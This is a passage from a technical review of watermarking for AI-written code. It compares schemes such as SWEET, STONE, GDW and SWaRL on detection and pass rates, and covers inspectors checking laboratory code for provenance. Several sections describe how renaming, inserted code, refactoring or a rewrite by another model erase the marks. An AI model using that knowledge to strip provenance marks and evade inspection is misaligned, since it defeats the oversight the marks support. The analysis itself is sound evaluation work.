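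A stricter goal is a watermark that survives changes and can't be detected without the key, even by computer analysis of many outputs. Earlier schemes generally needed entropy that grows with the size of the vocabulary. An even choice among 50,000 tokens has about 16 bits of entropy, far more than most tokens in code. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that much less can be enough. In a sufficiently long stretch of text, a fixed share of the tokens must have about one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary is.

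One watermarking method uses a pseudorandom code, a string of bits that looks random but that the key holder can recognise even after many of its bits have changed. The software picks each token to match a bit of the string whenever it can do so without changing the model's probabilities. Where only one token is possible, the bit may be wrong, which counts as one more error for the code to correct.

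The mark then survives random replacement of almost half the tokens. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is very hard for computers. This is roughly the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many equations about it, some of which are false. Extending the proof to random deletions requires either a stronger code that nobody has yet built or an assumption that errors follow a consistent pattern. Mazor and colleagues call the exact version of that assumption "overly restrictive to the point of being rather unrealistic", because tokens in real text depend on one another and vary in entropy.

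They also explain why low entropy limits how much editing any watermark can survive. If every token in a text is a coin toss between "Zero" and "One", someone who can change up to half of the tokens, of their choice, can turn it into any of more than half of all possible texts of that length. Either at least one of those texts escapes the detector, or the detector flags them all and would therefore flag a random text at least half the time.

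The 200-token function, with a fifth of its tokens free, could satisfy the entropy condition. But the theorem doesn't show whether 200 tokens are enough, because "sufficiently long" is a statement about very long texts.

### Published detection rates

Anthropic says that code generally carries less of Claude's watermark than some other kinds of text, because code often has to be exact. It compares this to completing "2 + 2 =", where the model has only one good answer. With a prompt like that, nearly all the candidates in SynthID-Text's tournament would be the same token, so the key could hardly affect which token is chosen.

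Anthropic adds that the watermark can use arbitrary choices of terms within code, such as those in comments. Comments are ordinary prose, so a well-commented function may carry much more of the mark than one without comments. But comments are also the safest part of a program to delete. Anthropic's remarks on proofreading suggest that small edits are also hard to identify. When Claude corrects someone's text, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few to detect. Much the same applies when an agent fixes one line of an engineer's function.

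OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo reports that in the company's tests, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described detection rates as "substantially lower" for subjects with less freedom in wording, such as mathematics.

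Anthropic's explanation gives no detection rate for code, and OpenAI's headline figures are for psychology. Sander and colleagues do provide rates for code, though from a research test rather than a commercial service. They had the open model Qwen3.5-9B solve 500 short Python exercises from a standard collection called MBPP and tested five unbiased watermarks, with a false positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark | Python answers detected within 256 tokens |
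|---|---|
| TextSeal | 39% |
| textGrain (Meta's reimplementation) | 46% |
| SynthID-Text | 50% |
| TextSeal2 | 55% |
| AutoMark's copula, a related research method | 59% |

On prose from the same model, these methods detected 81–91% of answers within 200 tokens, even at a tenth of the false positive rate. Allowing up to 512 tokens of code hardly helped, because most of the programs had already ended. Similarly, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch a little under half of functions like the 200-token example.

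The watermark was even harder to detect in mathematics. The same researchers had the model solve problems from AIME, an American competition, using speculative decoding. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors found the watermark in 1–4% of solutions within 256 tokens. Within 2,048 tokens, the rate ranged from 7% to 41%, depending on the method.

These results also suggest that adding more text may help less with code than the square-root formula predicts. In a separate test of TextSeal2, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For prose questions, doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the median z-score from 15.9 to 22.8, about as much as the formula predicts. For the Python exercises, the score rose only from 4.8 to 5.6. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since 34% of the positions in the Python reasoning followed a sequence of tokens that had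 already appeared, compared with 16% for the prose questions.

An inspector would sample a laboratory's training code, which comes in longer files than these exercises. Longer files give a detector more tokens to count, but the code must also fit the names and conventions of the code around it.

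## Watermarking schemes designed for code

The plain green-list method treats every token alike. In the 200-token function, it boosts green tokens even at the 160 positions where the boost can't change anything, and the detector then counts those positions along with the 40 that carry evidence. Designers of code watermarks try to find where a mark can safely go. Some use the model's uncertainty, others use the grammar of the programming language, and a few rewrite parts of the finished program.

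### Marking only the open choices

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SWEET, an early watermarking design for code. Before each token, the software computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software splits the vocabulary and boosts the green tokens as usual. Otherwise, it samples from the model's original probabilities. The detector computes the same entropies, ignores tokens below the threshold and calculates a z-score from the rest.

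For the 200-token function, the detector now counts only the 40 free tokens, of which 36 are green. An unmarked function would have 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so

z = (36 − 20) / 3.2 ≈ 5.1

The score for the same watermarked code rises from 2.3 to 5.1 because the detector no longer counts 160 tokens that add noise. By an exact calculation, about one in 11 million unmarked functions would have 36 or more green tokens out of 40.

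The threshold also helps keep the program working. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the token after `return` should have been `sum`, but the key had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list. The plain green-list method wrote `mean` and broke the function. SWEET does not apply the watermark to such a token if the model is confident enough about it.

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open model for code, on three sets of Python problems with tests: HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000. The human-written solutions average only 57 tokens, which makes detection hard for any method. To compare SWEET fairly with the plain green list, they looked for settings at which each method lowered the model's pass rate, the share of programs that pass their tests, by about a tenth. They measured detection rates at a false positive rate just under 5%.

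| Test set | Pass rate without a watermark | Green list: pass rate | Green list: detection rate | SWEET: pass rate | SWEET: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |

SWEET detects at least twice as many marked programs as the plain green list, with a similar or smaller drop in the number of programs that pass their tests. But these results are at a false positive rate of 5%, which is far too high for testing a whole repository. On Java problems, SWEET also detected fewer marked programs than the plain green list, 46% against 52%, although more of its programs passed.

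The operator has to choose the threshold. Raising it brings the pass rate closer to that of the unmarked model. Detection improves at first, then declines because the detector has too few tokens left to count. Lee and colleagues found that SWEET beat the green list over a wide range of thresholds, but the best results still required some tuning.

### The detector needs a model

Unlike a plain green-list detector, SWEET's detector needs a language model to compute how spread out the probabilities were for each token. It also needs the user's request, because the request changes those probabilities. For example, `sum` may be almost certain after the request "add up the values in this list", but without the request many other tokens are plausible at the same point.

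People checking code for a watermark will rarely have the prompt that produced it, so Lee and colleagues substituted five generic prompts, such as a comment asking for a solution, and averaged the z-scores. Detection on HumanEval got worse but was still better than with the plain green list. They also used the smaller LLaMA2-7B in place of LLaMA2-13B to check code that the larger model had written. Detection changed little, perhaps because both models were trained on the same data.

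A poor stand-in would lose much of the evidence. Suppose it identifies only 30 of the 40 free tokens in the example and wrongly labels 20 forced tokens as free. The detector then counts 50 tokens, of which about 37 are green, against 25 expected by chance. The z-score falls to 3.4, below the threshold of 4.

This is a serious drawback for inspections. The laboratory would have to give the inspector access to its model, supply a similar one, or run the detector itself and ask her to trust the result. A coding agent's request is also much longer than the one-line exercises in these tests, because it includes the files the agent has opened, the output of the tests it has run and everything it has written so far. An inspector could reconstruct the request only from the agent's logs, and if she had complete logs, she would have little need for a watermark.

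### Weights instead of a threshold

A threshold treats a token just above it like a wide-open choice and discards a token just below it. EWD, which Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, instead keeps every token and gives it a weight. In the simplest version, the weight W is the token's spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy. If G is the total weight of the green tokens, the score is

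z = (G − γ·ΣW) / √(γ(1−γ)·ΣW²)

where the sums run over all tokens. With the figures used earlier for spike entropy, a variable name with four equally likely options counts about 40 times as much as a closing bracket at 99%. A fully forced token counts for nothing. In the 200-token function, where tokens are either forced or free, EWD therefore gives the same 5.1 as SWEET if the free tokens are equally open. It should do better on real code, where many choices lie in between.

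Lu and colleagues calculated how often detectors would miss a watermarked 200-token text with an average spike entropy of 0.608, slightly below the 0.63 estimated earlier for a function made mostly of brackets. With a lenient z-score threshold of 2, a plain detector would miss 84% of such texts, SWEET's detector 42% and EWD 33%.

StarCoder then wrote programs with an ordinary green-list watermark, and all three detectors checked them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain detector found 33% of the marked HumanEval programs, SWEET's detector 46% and EWD 47%. The gap was wider on MBPP, where they found 12%, 41% and 57%, respectively. With the watermark, the model solved 31% of the HumanEval problems and 30% of the MBPP problems. Since EWD changes only the detector, an inspector could use it on code that already carries an ordinary green-list mark.

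But EWD also depends on the request. With a generic request on MBPP and a false positive rate of 5%, its detection rate fell from 74% to about 45%, based on the combined accuracy scores that Lu and colleagues report. Plain counting, which needs no request, had a detection rate of 35%, so EWD lost about three quarters of its advantage.

### Leaving the syntax alone

Kim, Park and Han (2025) object to SWEET in *Marking Code Without Breaking It* because a token the model is unsure about isn't always safe to change, as the earlier choice between `<` and `<=` showed. They measured the entropy of different types of token in Python code with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and found that keywords, such as `if`, `for` and `return`, had the highest average. A model that has just finished a line may be quite unsure whether the next one starts with `if` or `for`, but the choice changes what the program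 does.

Their scheme, STONE, therefore does not try to mark keywords, operators, brackets and other punctuation, type names, or spaces and line breaks. That leaves mainly names, comments, and values such as numbers and text. The software first draws a provisional token from the model's probabilities. If the token belongs to the syntax, the software leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it boosts the green tokens and draws again. The detector counts green tokens only among the non-syntax tokens, so it needs a list of syntax tokens but neither the model nor the request. Checking the HumanEval+ programs took under 5 seconds, compared with about 35 seconds for SWEET.

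HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests per problem to the earlier collections. On MBPP+, 57.1% of programs passed without a watermark, the same share passed with STONE, and 50.2% passed with SWEET. The differences were smaller on HumanEval+, where 59.5% passed without a watermark, 58.7% with STONE and 57.4% with SWEET. The gap between STONE and SWEET there is equivalent to about two of the 164 problems.

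Kim and colleagues measure detection by the chance that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one (the AUROC). Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. STONE reached 0.98 on MBPP+ and 0.78 on HumanEval+, compared with 0.87 and 0.71 for SWEET. An inspector can't tell from these figures how many marked programs she would find at a low false positive rate.

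The evidence that keywords cause SWEET's problems is weaker. On HumanEval+, only 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected for marking were syntax, and only about 1.2% were keywords. Most of the other syntax tokens were punctuation and whitespace. Changing those can also break a Python program, so leaving syntax unmarked may still be wise.

Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, put keywords, operators and punctuation into one group and names and values into another, and found that names and values had higher average entropy. Both this and the seemingly contradictory finding of Kim and colleagues can be true, because the two studies divided the tokens differently. Keywords may have fairly high entropy on average, while the many predictable brackets and commas lower the average for syntax as a whole. Either way, names look like a good place for a watermark.

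But names are often forced too after their first use. Suppose that, of the 160 forced tokens in the 200-token function, 80 are syntax and 80 are repeated names. STONE would count the 40 free tokens, of which 36 are green, and the 80 repeated names, of which about 40 are green by chance. That makes 76 green tokens out of 120, against an expected 60, for a z-score of about 2.9. This is higher than the plain detector's 2.3 but far below the 5.1 that SWEET can reach using the model.

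STONE also did worse when other researchers tested it. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, found three errors in the published program. One made the software use the same green list at every position, which raised the scores of unmarked code. Another made the generator and the detector select tokens differently. After correcting the errors, they had the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B write 820 programs for HumanEval+. The AUROC was 0.87, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector found only 43% of the marked programs. The unbiased watermarks that Sander and colleagues tested on short Python exercises did about as well. These STONE results also required a boost of 2. At 0.5, the boost that Kim and colleagues used on HumanEval+, the AUROC was about 0.64.

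### Using the grammar and the syntax tree

STONE uses the same list of syntax tokens everywhere in a program. A parser can do better by working out which tokens the grammar allows at each point. GDW, Yu and colleagues' scheme, runs a parser alongside the model and boosts only green tokens that could legally come next. After `array[i`, it may boost the closing bracket but never a semicolon. It also marks syntax, but boosts names and values twice as much, and the detector counts them double. Like STONE's, the detector needs no language model. The parser slows code generation by about 14%.

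Yu and colleagues compared the schemes by varying the strength of each one and averaging its detection score over a shared range of pass rates, with a false positive rate of 1%. GDW scored highest in every test. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for example, it scored 0.81, the plain green list 0.75 and STONE 0.67. STONE was at or near the bottom in most tests, possibly in part because of the errors in its published program, if Yu and colleagues ran that version. These averages are useful for ranking schemes, but they don't show how many programs work at the setting an operator would choose.

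The same tests cast some doubt on SWEET. With beam search, which explores several continuations at once and keeps the most promising, the plain green list scored 0.83 on HumanEval and SWEET scored 0.74. Much of the benefit of skipping low-entropy tokens may therefore depend on how the operator runs the model.

Following the grammar doesn't guarantee that a program works. CodeIP, a scheme from 2024, uses a separately trained predictor to predict the next token's type. When Kim and colleagues reran it on HumanEval+, detection was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.95, but only 1.8% of the programs passed their tests. CodeIP did much better in Yu and colleagues' comparison, so the low pass rate may be due more to the strength of the mark than to the idea. Still, a detection figure can be very misleading if it is reported without a pass rate.

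*Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Guo and Cheng, 2025) describes a watermarking system that learns which parts of a program have substitutes. During training, it analyses each program's syntax tree, which shows how the parts fit together. In the tree for `total + price * count`, the addition is at the top, with `total` on one branch and the multiplication on the other. When the model writes code, the system steers its choices where substitutes exist.

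It also takes the context into account when it assigns tokens to the green and red lists. A random split wastes some of the free choices. If `values` and `numbers` are the only suitable names and half the vocabulary is green, both names have the same colour about half the time, and choosing between them then provides no evidence of a watermark. Putting likely substitutes on opposite lists would avoid this. Guo and Cheng report a significant improvement in detection over existing methods, with negligible effect on whether the code works. Unlike SWEET, STONE and GDW, the system needs training first.

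### Marking finished code

All of these schemes steer the model as it writes. A watermark can also be added to finished code, which requires no access to the model. Choi and colleagues' tool rewrites small parts of a Python file to embed 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million different messages or a four-character name such as "gpt4".

A payload could help with a rule like Amodei's 14-day promise, under which an inspector has to know which model wrote the code. SWEET and STONE show only whether a mark is present. An operator could instead give each model its own key, but checking more keys increases the chance of a false positive. Testing a function against 100 keys with a threshold of 4 would raise the false positive rate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

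The tool hides some of the bits in how it writes variable names. It can write the same name as `num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`, and a choice among four styles carries two bits. If a name has only one word, the tool adds another, so that `n` becomes `n_count`. The remaining bits go into eight pairs of code patterns that are meant to do the same thing, with one bit for each place where a pattern occurs:

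| One form | The other form |
|---|---|
| `x = x + 1` | `x += 1` |
| `a < b` | `b > a` |
| `y == x` | `x == y` |
| a loop that adds items to a list | a one-line list comprehension |
| an `if`/`else` block | a one-line conditional |
| `a + b` | `b + a` |
| `[]` | `list()` |
| `== None` | `is None` |

In one example from Choi and colleagues, `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`. The new naming style carries two bits, and the reversed comparison carries one.

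The tool writes the message redundantly so that it can survive some damage. For example, a file of about 90 lines with 21 suitable names and 22 suitable patterns has room for 64 bits. The tool adds 8 check bits to the 24-bit message and uses the key to scatter two copies of each of the 32 bits across the file. The detector takes a majority vote on each bit. If an edit has changed one of the two copies, the vote is a tie and the detector treats the bit as missing. The check bits can restore up to three missing bits more than 99% of the time, but four only about 30% of the time. Longer files have room for more copies, so fewer votes end in a tie.

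On unedited code, the tool recovered the right message from all 1,750 marked test files and never found it in their unmarked versions. Its design implies a false positive rate of 1 in 16.8 million, but the test was too small to confirm this, since zero errors in 1,750 files is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The files also had to be long enough to hold the message. Even the group with the least room for a mark averaged about 41 lines, so a commit that changes twelve lines would usually be too short.

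It is less certain whether the marked programs still work. Choi and colleagues checked that every marked file was valid Python, but they didn't run the programs against tests. They argue that the rewrites preserve behaviour by design, but in Python that often depends on what the variables contain. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` makes no difference with whole numbers, but if `a` is "data" and `b` is "set", it turns "dataset" into "setdata". If `x` is a list, `x = x + y` builds a new list, while `x += y` changes the existing one, which another part of the program may be using. Renaming can also break a program. If the tool renames an input of `train` from `batch_size` to `BatchSize`, a call to `train(batch_size=32)` in another file will fail.

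The marked code may also look strange. Programmers normally keep to one naming style for ordinary variables, and many teams use software that flags departures from it. A file that mixes `BatchSize`, `learningRate` and `NUM_STEPS` would attract attention, and an automatic clean-up might unintentionally remove part of the mark.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines variable names with equivalent rewrites and error correction, but it can encode the same message in different ways, which makes its pattern harder to spot. It reports a detection accuracy of 99.2% and a loss of at most 0.14% in how well the programs work, an effect Choi and colleagues did not measure.

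A watermark added after code is written shows who marked the code, not who wrote it. Choi and colleagues tested the tool on 1,750 files, 1,250 of which were human solutions to competitive programming problems. The tool marked these as easily as it marked the output of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. A laboratory that ran the tool itself could mark its engineers' code or leave its agents' code unmarked.

Even if an honest outside provider marked all its output, the marks would be misleading. If an engineer pasted in a file she had written and asked for one correction, the whole file would come back marked. A watermark in the model's choice of tokens handles this case better because lines the model merely copies carry little or no mark.

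### Does a watermark make the output worse?

Watermarks might also do damage that pass rates don't measure, by making a model less accurate in general. Providers' best-known evidence against this is the Gemini test that Anthropic cites, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The mathematics of unbiased watermarks also suggests that they should do no harm on average. But in October 2026, Ye, Hu and colleagues reported in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* that all six watermarks they tested caused models to make factual errors, and the paper's subtitle says that "production watermarking" causes hallucinations.

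They gave a model a paragraph based on Wikipedia and asked for facts that the paragraph contained, such as a date or a quantity. Each test had 1,000 questions, and the model answered each one with and without a watermark under the same settings. The researchers subtracted the answers that the watermark had turned from wrong to right from those it had turned from right to wrong. They also adjusted each watermark so that its detector reached the same detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Besides the green list, SWEET, Gumbel-max and a version of SynthID, they tested DiPmark, which adjusts token probabilities while preserving them on average, and GumbelSoft, a variant of Gumbel-max that produces more varied answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

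| Watermark | At 50% detection | At 90% detection | At 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The watermark may replace a correct token directly, for example by favouring "May 21" over "May 12". It may also change an earlier word, such as "meeting" to "session", which leads the model to give less weight to the paragraph with the facts. When they stopped the green-list watermark from affecting factual tokens, the loss at 90% detection fell from 12.9 points to 2.4, so most of the damage in that case was direct.

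The design's strengths are that it compares answers to the same questions, holds detection rates equal, and counts improvements as well as errors. The results were also similar for two other open models. But the word "production" overstates what was tested. The researchers did not test any company's service, and their models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The SynthID-style watermark was also a research implementation.

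Some of the settings were also stronger than any provider would be likely to use. Answers copied from a paragraph leave little choice of words, so a detector can reach 90% only if the watermark is strong. At that strength, the green list raised the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, from 1.45 to 13. One marked answer gives a blood sugar reading in "milligrm/dltrange", an error users would notice.

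The losses for Gumbel-max and SynthID are smaller but harder to explain. If an unbiased watermark uses independent-looking numbers at every step, the probability of each complete answer is unchanged when averaged over keys, and so is the expected accuracy. A loss of about 3 points on 1,000 questions, repeated across three models, is probably not due to chance. It might come from reusing a key or from the way the researchers adjusted the watermark's strength. Plain Gumbel-max has no strength setting, so they must have varied something else to reach three different detection rates, and that change might itself have affected accuracy. The paper gives the loss without a watermark as zero, which is true by definition, so a second run of the unmarked model with different random numbers would have been a useful check.

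The Gemini ratings don't settle the question either, because a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer with a wrong date. Neither study tested whether code works. Lee and colleagues' older experiments did, and they included an unbiased scheme called EXP-EDIT, a relative of Gumbel-max. Its pass rates were almost the same as the unmarked model's: 33.6% against 33.4% on HumanEval, 37.5% against 37.8% on MBPP and 26.2% against 26.3% on DS-1000.

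At those settings, however, EXP-EDIT was nearly useless as a watermark, with a detection rate between 4% and 9% at a false positive rate of almost 5%. The researchers had set a low temperature, which helps a model write correct code but leaves few choices for the watermark to influence. When they raised the temperature to 1, the detection rate on HumanEval rose to 43%, but the pass rate of the unmarked model fell from 33.4% to 18.3%. The higher temperature caused that drop, and the watermark itself did no measurable harm to the code. StarCoder dates from 2023, and newer models probably lose less accuracy at a higher temperature.

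## What survives editing, refactoring and rewriting

Most of the changes that weaken or remove a watermark are ordinary engineering, not attempts to hide who wrote the code. For example, a reviewer might ask for a clearer name, someone might add error handling after a crash, and a year later another agent might move the whole project to a new framework.

Choi and colleagues sort changes to code into four levels, from shallowest to deepest. The first is formatting, which includes layout and comments. The second covers renaming and added statements, and the third covers restructuring, such as turning a loop into a one-line expression. The fourth is a complete rewrite by another model. Months of human revision usually combine changes from the first three levels.

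### Why one edit can cost several tokens of evidence

Most watermarks choose which tokens to favour, the "green list", by hashing the key with one or more preceding tokens. If an engineer changes `numbers` to `prices`, the detector computes a different green list for the next token, which is now green only by chance. The edit spoils the evidence from both the name and the token after it, or from four tokens if the scheme hashes three preceding tokens.

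Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than replacing a solid block of the same size, because every changed token also disrupts the hash for the few tokens after it, and in a solid block most of those are being replaced anyway. If an engineer changes a tenth of the tokens at random, about 81% of the evidence survives when the hash uses one preceding token, and 66% when it uses three. If she changes a quarter of them, the figures are 56% and 32%. Rewriting one 50-token branch of a 200-token function also changes a quarter of the tokens, but leaves nearly three quarters of the evidence with either hash. Renaming a variable that appears six times is a scattered edit, since it changes six places.

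In the 200-token function, marking made 36 of the 40 free tokens green, and a detector that can pick out the free tokens gave it a z-score of 5.1. Suppose that later edits cut the 36 to 28. Then

z = (28 − 20) / 3.2 ≈ 2.5

About one in 120 unmarked functions has 28 or more green tokens out of 40, compared with one in 11 million that has at least the original 36. The score from a plain detector, which counts all 200 tokens, falls from 2.3 to 1.1.

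Escaping detection takes a fair amount of editing. Half of the tokens that the edits disturb are still green by chance, so the edits have to disturb 20 of the 40 free tokens. If the edits fall at random, that means changing about 29% of the function's tokens when the hash uses one preceding token, but only 16% when it uses three.

### Formatting and comments

Reformatting doesn't affect Choi and colleagues' watermark, which is added after the code is generated. Their detector reads names and code patterns from the syntax tree, which stays the same when someone changes the spacing or deletes a comment. Watermarks in a model's choice of tokens lack this protection because spaces and line breaks are also tokens. Even a scheme that leaves them unmarked may hash them with the key to choose the next green list.

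Comments and explanations can hold most of the evidence of a watermark. In *Code Acrostic*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) had a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, answer the HumanEval problems and then removed all natural language from its answers. The detection rate fell from 87% to 16% for SWEET, from 87% to 21% for EWD, and from 24% to 17% for the plain green list.

In their printed example, Lin and colleagues removed a paragraph that followed the function and explained how it works. An engineer would see such a paragraph in a chat window but would seldom commit it. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to what an inspector would find in a repository, and the 87% mostly reflects ordinary prose.

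Lin and colleagues' own scheme held up better, but removing the explanations still cut detection from 85% to 35% of marked functions. The scheme uses a large collection of text to list the tokens that are followed by many different tokens, then applies the watermark only after those. The detector needs this list and the key but no language model.

### Renaming, added statements and restructuring

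*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of watermarks in edited code. It used two older open models, Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B, to complete HumanEval functions with either an ordinary green-list watermark or Unigram, a variant that uses one fixed green list for the whole text. Edits should damage a fixed-list watermark less, because changing one token does not affect whether the next one counts as green.

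The functions averaged only about 100 tokens, and the detectors found fewer than 30% of them individually. Suresh and colleagues therefore tested three functions at a time, with a z-score threshold of 3. A program then made five random edits of one kind, all of which left the functions' behaviour unchanged. For Llama-7B, the detection rates were:

| Kind of edit | Green list | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
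| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renaming variables | 57% | 20% |
| Adding print statements | 58% | 32% |
| Adding code that has no effect | 38% | 1% |
| Wrapping statements in error handling | 22% | 11% |
| A random mixture | 34% | 14% |

The results for CodeLlama-7B were similar. Across both models, the detection rate fell below 50% in 16 of the 20 combinations of watermark and edit.

Unigram did worse than the ordinary green list, which is surprising given its design. One likely reason is that its list is fixed, so a green name counts every time it appears, and renaming it can remove many green tokens at once. Inserted code also repeats the same few tokens, and if the key happens to make them red, every insertion lowers the score. In the ordinary green-list tests, inserted code raised the false positive rate from zero to 6%, probably because the repeated fragments added the same pairs to many files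 and those pairs happened to be green. Counting each distinct pair only once would reduce this effect.

These models are very old, and five edits are a lot for such short functions. Adding useless code or error handling changed more than a fifth of the tokens. But engineers add error handling and print statements all the time, and those edits alone hid a large share of the marked code from detection.

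Newer schemes hold up better against small edits, though some miss many watermarked programs even before any editing. When Choi and colleagues tested their corrected version of STONE at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 42.8% of unedited watermarked programs and 39.5% after they renamed eight variables. Eight kinds of restructuring, such as reversing comparisons, each left detection at 39.5% or 39.6%. These similar figures suggest that most of the loss came from a step that all the tests shared, perhaps parsing the program and printing it again.

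Their own after-the-fact tool failed more abruptly. In files averaging about 41 lines, it recovered the message 98% of the time after four renames but only 2% after eight, because eight renames damaged more bits than the error correction could repair. In files averaging 463 lines, which hold many more copies of each bit, it recovered the message every time after 16 renames. Swapping the operands throughout a file, as in changing `a + b` to `b + a`, cut recovery to 42% in the short files and 82% in the long ones.

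Older marks added after the code is generated are even more fragile. One called ACW applies 45 rewriting rules to the code, and its detector checks whether applying them again would change anything. In Choi and colleagues' tests, any one kind of edit was enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

### Months of revision

The closest published evidence on heavier human editing comes from prose. According to 樊, OpenAI's detector found the textGrain watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate to 66%, and replacing a quarter lowered it to 17%.

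These figures fit the idea that one edit disrupts the watermark in several tokens. If the detection scores follow a bell curve and the false positive rate was 1% throughout, the average signal fell by about 27% when 10% of the words were replaced, and by about 63% when 25% were. The loss was roughly two and a half to three times the share of words replaced.

Code usually starts with a weaker signal. In Meta's tests with short Python programs, SynthID-Text's detector found half of the unedited programs at a false positive rate of 1%. The same relative losses would lower its detection rate to about 27% and 7%. Real revisions might weaken the watermark less, because programmers often replace whole blocks and leave the rest alone.

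Version control keeps old versions of code, so an inspector can test a function as it was first committed, whereas a teacher may have just the edited essay. Only changes made before that commit, such as automatic formatting and the engineer's own corrections, can then affect the result.

This works only if the history is intact. Many teams combine the commits from a piece of work into one before adding it to the main project, which can discard the agent's first draft. Copying files into a new repository also starts a new history. The signed record of code changes that Scher suggests for research bans would help preserve the evidence, especially if laboratories had to record each agent's output before anyone edited it. But a laboratory that kept such a record honestly could also record which changes its agents made, and the watermark would then serve mainly as a check on the record.

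### A rewrite by another model

Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor 250 watermarked files without changing what the programs did. Even with the tool's strongest error correction, the watermark survived in none of the files rewritten by GPT-4.1, 0.4% each for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and 1.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. It survived in 32.8% of the files rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the five models.

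The older model often renamed only some of the variables, or reorganised the program but kept the original names. The stronger models chose nearly all of the names and structure afresh. The watermark's survival rate therefore depended on how much of the original text the rewriter kept, so the watermark is likely to survive less often as models improve.

Choi and colleagues also prove that no mark of this type, added after the code is written, can survive a rewrite that depends only on what the program does. Their marking tool changes a program's form but not its behaviour, so a rewriter that uses only the behaviour produces the same range of programs from marked and unmarked code. The detector can then recover the message only by chance.

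The proof is correct, but it relies on a strong assumption. A real model reads the code and may keep names, comments or unusual constructions, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. It may also have to keep names that other files use, such as those of functions they call. The test results matter more than the theorem here, because even models from 2024 and 2025 behaved almost as the theorem assumes.

They don't directly measure watermarks in a model's choice of tokens. But those marks should also disappear from any passage that an unmarked model rewrites from scratch, because the key didn't influence the new choices. If the rewriting model has its own watermark, an inspector could tell that it produced the current version but might learn nothing about the first model.

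### Designs meant to last

Two recent schemes try to make the mark depend less on exact tokens. One of them, *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to write code in a recognisable way using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output.

For each task, the model writes up to four programs. A second neural network, the detector, scores how recognisable each program is as the model's work, and automatic tests score how well it runs. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like those with high combined scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers periodically retrain the detector on the model's latest programs. The mark can be any habit that the detector recognises and the tests permit. Unlike the other schemes' marks, it is part of the model's weights.

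Javidnia and colleagues then had two other models refactor the code. They measured detection by the AUROC:

| Watermark and test set | Before refactoring | After refactoring by Qwen2.5-3B | After refactoring by DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET, HumanEval | 0.798 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| SWaRL, HumanEval | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| SWEET, MBPP | 0.898 | 0.787 | 0.747 |
| SWaRL, MBPP | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.884 |

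SWaRL lost less of its detectability than SWEET in every comparison. Javidnia and colleagues report that SWaRL lost 2% to 9% of its AUROC. This understates the damage because random guessing scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, SWaRL lost 5% to 21% of its advantage over guessing, while SWEET lost 28% to 38%. On HumanEval, SWEET was still slightly easier to detect after refactoring because it had started higher.

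SWaRL also kept the code working. The model solved 58.2% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, up from 55.2% before the reinforcement learning, probably because the training rewarded programs that passed tests. On MBPP, detection stayed high even after the researchers renamed half of the identifiers.

The refactoring test was too easy, though. The two rewriting models had about 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the open models that erased nearly every mark in Choi and colleagues' test had 30 to 32 billion. The two models are also much weaker than the coding agents that engineers use in late 2026. SWaRL may survive light refactoring by a small model, but these results give little reason to expect it to survive a thorough rewrite by a current model. An inspector would also have to measure SWaRL's false positive rate on code like the laboratory's, as with SynthID-Text's trained detector.

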